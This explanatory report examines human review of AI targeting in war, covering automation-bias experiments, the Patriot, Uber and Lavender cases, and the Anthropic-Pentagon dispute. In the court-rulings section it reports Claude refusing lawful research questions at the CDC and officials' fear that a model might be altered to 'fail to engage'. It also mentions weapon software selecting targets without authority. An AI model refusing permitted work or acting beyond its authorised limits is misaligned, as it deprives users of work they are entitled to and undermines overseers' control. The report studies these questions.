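| Catches 30% of errors | 70 | 810 | 90 | 8.0% |
| Rejects one proposal in ten at random | 90 | 810 | 90 | 10% |

The random reviewer prevents ten wrong strikes, but only by reducing strikes of every kind. If *c* is the share of errors a reviewer catches and *f* is the share of correct targets they wrongly reject, review multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong strikes by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *c*). Without review, the ratio is 9 to 1. The better reviewer raises it to about 40 to 1 and the weaker one to less than 12 to 1, while the random one leaves it unchanged.

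The number of errors a reviewer can catch depends on the information they see. Suppose 30 of the 100 errors are visible in the machine's data, such as a box drawn around a shed. The other 70 occur because the data are misleading. A phone may have changed hands, or a record may be out of date. A reviewer who sees only these data and catches 80 per cent of the visible errors catches 24 and leaves 76 wrong strikes. Even a perfect reviewer would leave 70, because nothing on the screen separates those cases from the correct ones. To catch more, the reviewer needs information that isn't wrong in the same cases as the machine's data, such as fresh video or a report from someone who has seen the building.

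### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, leads people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). People can also trust machines too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. The crew of the *Vincennes* did this when they disregarded their computers.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively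 tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on participants' knowledge and experience of AI. It was an estimated 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

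The experiment is better evidence of who relies on AI than of how often that reliance causes errors. The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task in May 2025. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main test used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 per cent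 for the civilians (15.0 to 21.3).

The cadets did better than the civilians, which goes against the expectation that soldiers would be especially prone to automation bias because they work under time pressure. The study does not show why. The cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, although the estimates adjust for this. The civilians had also taken part three years earlier, in 2022, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues think military education may have helped but say they cannot prove it. The earlier link with AI background did not reappear, though the statistical model tested only for a straight-line effect and would have missed a curved one.

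Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the label did not indicate accuracy. Responding to such labels will make soldiers safer only if the testing behind them is good.

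The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that whatever protected cadets from automation bias did not prevent algorithm aversion. That figure is a doubtful measure of distrust, because it seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change. Each cadet saw five easy aircraft and got AI advice on about four in nine of them, which makes about 520 trials with advice in total, and the analysis covers nearly all of them (516).

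Both experiments probably made automation bias less likely than in service, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An operator usually sees the picture with the machine's label already on it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested that arrangement in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who graded mammograms shown with a grade that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the right grade 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

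Reviewers can perform worse when software is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Rare errors are also harder to spot. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

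If those rates applied to strikes, a reviewer checking 1,000 proposals would miss 16 of 100 errors, or 3 of 10 with more accurate software. The total missed falls, but the reviewer misses a larger share of the errors when they are rare, so an army shouldn't rely on the reviewer to catch a rare disaster.

No public experiment appears to have tested currently serving targeting officers as they use their wartime software on real intelligence while a commander waits for the answer. The best evidence from real operations comes from accidents.

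### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. In March a battery mistook a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In April another mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

The Patriots did well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. It said there was often too little data to establish exactly why the friendly-fire incidents happened, but it identified three shortfalls:

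- The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.
- Batteries had weak links to other radars and headquarters, so a crew could be "very much alone".
- The Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

Trusting the software makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to question each track. In Iraq, however, there were nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Operators who had learned to expect missiles would have found the false alarms easy to believe.

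An Army briefing in 2003 acknowledged that officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the sky had "atrophied" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

Britain and the United States gave different accounts of the Patriot crew's part in the Tornado shootdown, which killed two allied airmen. The Register (2004) quotes a British finding that the American troops were inexperienced, "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions" and short of equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and said the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed its procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. Both accounts can be true, because a crew whose procedures tell it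 to trust the machine can follow them correctly and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

The board recommended more operator oversight and control, better identification, and shared radar data. The crew would have needed all of these. More control over the launch would have given them a chance to hold fire, but they would have had little reason to do so without a working identification signal or tracking data from another radar.

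### The Uber crash in Tempe

A person supervising a machine faces a different difficulty, because nothing happens for long periods. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a human on the loop, an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before the car reacted,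 to avoid sudden braking on false alarms, so the operator heard a warning only 0.2 seconds before impact.

The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down. The board concluded that her phone had distracted her and named her inattention as the probable cause. An attentive operator would probably have had time to brake or swerve. The board also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Some months earlier, the company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

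Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The Tempe crash is a clear case of an error of omission. The same error could happen with supervised weapons, since a sailor watching an automatic gun may see thousands of uneventful hours before the one second when intervention is needed. An important difference is that Uber's operator had an independent view of the road, while the sailor may see only what the gun's radar shows.

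### Lavender

The best-known dispute about human review in war concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described it in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reprints, one officer said that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and that they personally spent about 20 seconds checking that each target was a man. Another said they had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*.

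The officers also said that the army approved extensive use of Lavender after a random sample showed it to be 90 per cent accurate, Ynetnews reports. That implies the same error rate as in the model above, 100 wrong names in every 1,000. A check on the target's sex would catch few of them. If 10 of the 100 were women, it would still leave 90 men whom the software had wrongly marked as fighters.

At its peak the system reportedly marked 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review them all in about 206 hours. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 names would be wrong, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on it.

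The IDF disputes most of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. Its directives require an independent check by analysts, and commanders must also assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

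Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts are partly compatible. In both, software gathers the data and a person then looks at the result. They differ on what that person did. An army directive is evidence of what analysts were supposed to do, and the officers' testimony of what some of them did under pressure. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name may also have been unaware of checks that others made later.

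Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and cite a later Washington Post investigation. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. That would shift responsibility from reviewers to commanders without making the list more accurate. If a commander accepts weaker evidence that someone is a fighter, the list grows and its error rate rises before any reviewer sees it.

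RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the army's systems. The 20-second figure should therefore be treated as testimony from people who were there, not as a measured average. The quality of the data may matter more than the review time. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If so, an officer who spent 20 minutes on the same data would still have missed many of the errors.

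### Criticisms of oversight rules

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight. He argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them. As a result, he says, the policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to use and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the flaws.

The model shows how this could happen with weapons. A commander who would not trust the software alone might let it propose 1,000 strikes if somebody reviews them, then raise the number to 5,000 if the review seems to work. If a tenth of the proposals are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors in 5,000 proposals leaves 100 wrong strikes, as many as 1,000 proposals would have produced with no reviewer.

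Green's argument is weaker where people have shown they can catch errors, as the cadets did when they resisted wrong advice more than 90 per cent of the time. It is also weaker where the alternative to a flawed machine is worse, as it may be for a ship under missile attack. Green would keep oversight, but he would have agencies show that an algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works in tests before they use either. US weapons reviewers already ask whether operators can exercise judgment in practice, but the directive doesn't specify what share of errors operators must catch.

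In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash. She used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. This misplaced blame is different from a responsibility gap, in which there is nobody to blame.

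The Tempe crash fits this argument only in part. The operator was the only person a court punished, although Uber had chosen the one-second pause and the single-person crew. But she could probably have prevented the death, so she was not merely a scapegoat. The argument applies more strongly to a reviewer who has only the machine's data. In the model, it might be fair to hold that reviewer responsible for missing the 30 visible errors, but not for the other 70.

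Three law professors, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, argued in 2023 that lawmakers too often add a person to an automated system without deciding what that person is for, which they called the "slap a human in it" approach. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, applies their criticism to the US military. He objects that the idea of a loop sets no threshold for how much a person must contribute, and that it draws attention away from the people who make decisions earlier. He wants the Pentagon to require meaningful human control at several stages of a system's development and use, instead of judging AI by whether a human is in the loop.

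Crootof and her colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop might have, including correcting errors, taking responsibility, protecting the dignity of those affected and slowing a process down. Each role requires something different, as these examples from military robots show.

| Purpose of the person | What they need | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch errors | Independent information and enough time to use it | Test how many known errors they find |
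| Take responsibility | Knowledge of the weapon's faults and real authority to refuse | Ask what they knew, and whether refusals led to punishment |
| Show mercy | A view of the person they may kill, and freedom to hold fire | Examine the display and the orders |
| Slow an escalating crisis | A pause that nobody can skip, and contact with senior commanders | Rehearse false alarms |

This criticism is the most useful one for rule writers because it leads to testable requirements. It also explains why the same rule can succeed at one purpose and fail at another. For example, an officer with 20 seconds and a name on a screen can take formal responsibility for a strike but can do little to correct errors in the target list.

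### Measures that could help reviewers

Giving reviewers information independent of the machine has the best support. It has worked in the field at least once, in 1979, when officers used such information to dismiss a false nuclear alarm. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 research review by Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about a machine's output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely. This is a problem for proposals to have the display give the machine's reasons, since a plausible reason for a wrong target may persuade the operator to approve it.

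Engineers could also hide the machine's label until the reviewer has recorded their own judgment. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people choosing ingredients for healthier meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made participants decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or click to see it. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations did, but participants disliked the ones that worked best. There seems to be no published test of such designs in real targeting, where a unit in a hurry would have a strong motive to switch them off.

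A minimum review time is easy to write into a rule and check in a log. The waiting period in Buçinca's experiment gives it some indirect support, but there is no public field evidence that it improves decisions about targets. A reviewer can wait out the minimum without looking at the evidence, and extra time adds little if they have nothing more to examine. It also can't apply to a ship's gun that must fire within seconds. A minimum is most useful as protection against commanders who demand faster approvals, and it should come with a second source of information.

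Seeded errors are false proposals that supervisors mix in with real ones to see whether reviewers notice them. Airports already use similar software, which inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. Seeding errors measures reviewers' performance during ordinary work. It also makes errors less rare, which should help reviewers stay alert.

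A unit would need many seeded errors, which supervisors plant among the machine's proposals, to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 67 to 89 per cent. The results also apply only to the kinds of error that the supervisors included. In a live targeting system, engineers would have to make sure that approving a false proposal could never release a weapon. No armed force is publicly known to use seeded errors this way, so their value in targeting is still a reasonable guess from other work.

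In a 2000 study of a simulated flying task, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong automated advice) but not errors of omission (missing problems the automation didn't flag). Such training therefore seems more useful for operators who approve targets than for those who supervise an automatic gun. Teams of two did no better than people working alone, which is a reason to doubt that a second reviewer adds much when both see the same screen. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from military training, but nobody has shown that a particular course reduces wrongful strikes in combat.

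Armed forces could also measure how often reviewers reject the machine's proposals. A high rate proves little on its own. The better reviewer in the model rejects 170 of the 1,000 proposals, but someone who rejected 170 at random would still leave 83 wrong strikes. A low rate is more informative because it limits the share of errors that reviewers can be catching. If a share *e* of the proposals is wrong and reviewers reject a share *R* of all proposals, they catch at most *R*/*e* of the errors. With 10 per cent of proposals wrong and 2 per cent rejected, they catch at most one error in five.

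An inspector could make that calculation without seeing secret code, as long as the armed force had an honest estimate of its software's error rate. If commanders set a quota for rejections, reviewers could meet it by rejecting targets at random, and the measure would lose its value. No armed force appears to publish its rejection rates, so there is no field evidence that monitoring them improves review.

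## What leads developers to keep human control, and what weakens it

Designing a weapon around an operator is expensive because the weapon needs a radio link, a control station and a display, and the customer has to train and pay the people who use them. Developers often do it even where no law requires it. These developers include arms companies, the military offices that write the specifications, and the AI companies whose models armed forces use.

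### Commanders and recall

Commanders influence which weapons an armed force buys and can refuse to use them. They want to know what a weapon will do near their own troops and to be able to call it back. In 2007 the Royal Air Force placed an urgent order with the manufacturer of the Brimstone missile to let a person guide it. That year the US Army sent three armed ground robots, called SWORDS, to Iraq but never let them fire in combat, even though soldiers would have controlled the guns remotely. Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground robots, warned in 2008 that after one really bad accident it could take 10 or 20 years to try again.

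Jamming and a shortage of operators weaken the pressure to keep human control, because a commander gains little from a recall button that rarely works or that nobody is free to press. Distance also weakens it, because a mistake far away won't hit anyone on the commander's own side. A commander has strong reasons to want control over a gun that moves with an infantry platoon, but much less reason to want it over a drone that flies 40 kilometres into an enemy city.

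### A shorter approval procedure

Pentagon policy gives developers a reason to keep a human operator, because semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review that most autonomous weapons do. If a company expects to earn $2 million a month from a munition, a nine-month review delays $18 million of income, and a competitor may win the order in the meantime.

This gives the company a reason to include an approval mode but not to make the approval effective, because the weapon qualifies for the shorter procedure even if the operator has poor information and ten seconds to decide. The company can also prepare the hardware for a search mode and wait for a customer to ask for it. The incentive to include an approval mode weakens further if officials grant waivers freely or speed up the review, and it would disappear if they abolished the review.

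### Covering for unreliable recognition

A company can sell a weapon whose software isn't good enough to work alone if a human operator is involved. The army then has to provide the operator's time, and it loses the correct targets that the operator wrongly rejects. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the software makes mistakes.

Count the value of a correct strike as 1 and the cost of a wrong one as *L*. If a share *e* of the software's proposals is wrong, and the operator catches a share *c* of the errors, wrongly rejects a share *f* of the correct targets and costs *w* per review, then the operator is worth having when

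*ecL* > (1 − *e*)*f* + *w*.

Suppose the operator catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of correct targets, and each review loses the army 5 per cent of the value of a correct strike. If 10 per cent of proposed targets are wrong, the army should keep the operator as long as the harm from a wrong strike is more than 1.75 times the value of a correct one. If engineers cut the error rate to 1 per cent, the threshold rises to about 19 times. People tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, which would raise the threshold further.

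Better software therefore removes the reason to keep the operator, even if the operator works as well as before. An army that counts only its own casualties and wasted munitions in *L* will drop the operator much sooner than one that also counts civilian deaths at full weight.

### Accidents, lawsuits and the contractor defence

A company whose machine kills the wrong person may lose customers. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, about 14 months after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Weapons makers seem to suffer less. The Patriot shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, and Poland, Romania and Sweden have since bought it. These governments needed protection against missiles, had few alternatives and could expect the manufacturer to improve the system.

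Lawsuits could add to the pressure, but American law protects military contractors from many of them. In 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards and could not be pushed open against the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by 5 votes to 4 that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

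- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Suppose the Army approves detailed specifications for a munition with a search mode, and the munition attacks a lorry instead of a launcher. The manufacturer has a good legal defence if it built what the Army approved and disclosed the software's known error rate. This gives the manufacturer a reason to report faults, but not to insist on an operator. The defence may be weaker for software that learns from examples, because nobody can specify precisely what it will treat as a launcher. The defence also doesn't cover manufacturing faults, such as a badly fitted antenna.

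American law also gives weapons developers little financial reason to worry about civilians abroad. Relatives of people killed when the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner sued the US government and companies that had supplied the ship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*, because the government has not agreed to be sued over combat operations. The court extended that protection to the companies.

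### Export customers, investors and employees

Governments apply their own rules to the weapons they buy abroad. Britain, for example, requires "context-appropriate human involvement", so a munition with a mode that requires operator approval has more potential customers than one without. This may be one reason companies such as STM and Anduril emphasise the operator's role in public. But a weapon that also has an autonomous mode suits customers who want to use that mode, and the seller usually has little control over how the weapon is used after delivery.

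Investors can sell their shares or refuse to lend, though others may take their place. Some have openly supported human control. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief from a business association, the Omidyar Network and other investors supporting Anthropic, an AI company that refused to let the Pentagon use its model in fully autonomous weapons. Government lawyers have pointed out that Anthropic's valuation rose during the dispute, so refusing does not necessarily drive investors away. But a court had blocked most of the government's penalties by then, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would have reacted to the full penalties.

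Employees have more leverage when their skills are rare. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, and Google dropped the promise from its published principles in February 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI and Google employees personally filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers did not have to follow their advice.

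### Public opinion

Polls find broad opposition to autonomous weapons. In late 2020, the polling company Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Ipsos told them that the United Nations was reviewing weapons that, unlike the drones of the time, could select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. Across the countries, 62 per cent were opposed and 21 per cent were in favour.

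These figures predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the question did not mention an enemy who might use the same weapons, which probably matters a lot. In a 2016 study, Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when he described them as more effective than the alternatives or as a way to protect US troops. The answers also don't show whether the issue would affect how people vote. A company that sells weapons to governments has no ordinary consumers to lose, so public opinion affects it mainly through politicians, employees and recruits.

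### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's demand

In the best-documented dispute over a developer's limits, Anthropic lost much of its government business for refusing to drop two of them. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, signed 27 August 2026).

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024. The military has used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude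 Gov and had no technical means of stopping it. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

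Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in emails and then in public. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He did not oppose them in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. He objected that current AI systems are not reliable enough and that proper safeguards don't exist yet. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

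The Pentagon's main argument was about who decides how the military uses AI. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that month that the department did not want to use AI "to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to the Maryland radio station WFMD.

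If Parnell was right, Anthropic's limit would not have blocked anything the Pentagon then planned to do. But US law does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" would have covered any such weapons that senior officials later approved. Parnell described what the Pentagon intended, which his successors could change without asking Anthropic.

Anthropic's limit was also narrower than a human-in-the-loop requirement. Amodei's definition of fully autonomous weapons might not cover a weapon that selects its own targets while a person watches, because it still has a human on the loop. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy.

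### The supply-chain-risk designation

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

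At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for departments such as Defense. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end their commercial dealings with the company, including work unrelated to the military. He accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

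The Pentagon's written case is a four-page memo of 2 March by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that:

- Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation;
- the company wanted terms of use stricter than the law, and an approval role in operational decisions;
- it had become increasingly hostile through the press while negotiations continued;
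- its leaders had questioned a use of Claude in active operations that the existing terms clearly allowed.

Michael later explained the second point in a court declaration, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. That would be a serious problem in a war, because a commander might need an answer within minutes. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits.

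She also noted that the government had backed away from the first point. Anthropic submitted unchallenged evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and that the military and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Government lawyers then argued that a future version might be sabotaged. The questioning of an operation turned out to be a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

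On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged Hegseth in two courts because he had used two laws, which define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 of Title 10, the part of US law on the armed forces, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may do so, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

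In California, Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic in August. She found that the company did not meet the Section 3252 definition, that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon can choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during an active conflict. The court upheld the designation by 2 votes to 1 on 25 September. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that Anthropic was "willing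 and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

Katsas relied partly on tasks that Claude had refused to perform for government users. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at an agency. The California record describes such an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model's training can interfere with lawful work, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov.

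The rulings conflict directly on free speech, since Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, while Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. They do not contradict each other on the definition of a supply chain risk, because the majority held that the 2018 act requires no hostile intent. The majority also held that the Pentagon's failure to follow the act's required procedures before excluding the company was a harmless error. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, said the decision would let the defence secretary make a contractor choose between accepting his demands and being labelled a national security threat.

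Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop its contractors from using Anthropic, unless they would build Claude into systems the armed forces depend on.

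Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic in a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that no company can keep a promise of safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision was publicly known in early December.

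Until the court acts, Lin's order protects Anthropic from the wider boycott, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) points out that a single government win was enough to create risks for companies that depend on Anthropic's models.

A designation is a strong threat because it puts far more revenue at risk than a single contract. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, with income from defence contractors and related customers falling by 50 to 100 per cent. A company might give up one contract to keep a safeguard, but most would find it much harder to lose other customers too.

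### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break and published part of the contract. It allows the military to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes but prohibits the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
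|---|---|---|
| Lawful military uses | Most, with two exceptions | All |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where existing rules require human control |
| Source of the limit | The company's judgment of what its model can do safely | Law and Pentagon policy |
| Means of enforcing it | Contract only; the company cannot see how the military uses Claude Gov | Contract, operation only from the cloud, OpenAI's own safety software and security-cleared staff |

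OpenAI's clause forbids very little that the Pentagon allows, because Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but not human approval of each target. If senior officials approved a weapon that selects its own targets, it is hard to see which rule would still require the human control that the clause refers to. OpenAI said the contract fixes the rules in force when it signed, so a later revision of the directive would not loosen the limit, but the limit is still only as strict as the 2023 rules.

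The restriction to the cloud is a more practical obstacle, because a drone that has lost its link cannot use a model in a data centre. But a model in the cloud could still select targets for drones before they take off or while their links work. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's technical safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo published by the news site The Information. He was criticising a competitor, and outsiders cannot test the safeguards. OpenAI has more technical means of enforcing its limits than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, although OpenAI's limits are looser.

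Whichever terms are better, the Pentagon had another supplier the same day. If one company refuses, the armed forces may get a somewhat worse model or wait a little longer. A refusal changes the outcome only if the company has no close competitor or its competitors also refuse.

### NSPM-11's contract clauses

NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09, also has clauses on ending contracts and on vendors' power to disable systems. These are the two kinds of leverage that Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about.

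Officials can enforce the terms they want because they can end a contract. A supplier that may lose the work has a reason to drop a restriction before anyone asks, and to avoid proposing a new one, such as a minimum time for human review. Officials could also use this power to protect human control, by ending the contract of a supplier whose software selected targets without authority.

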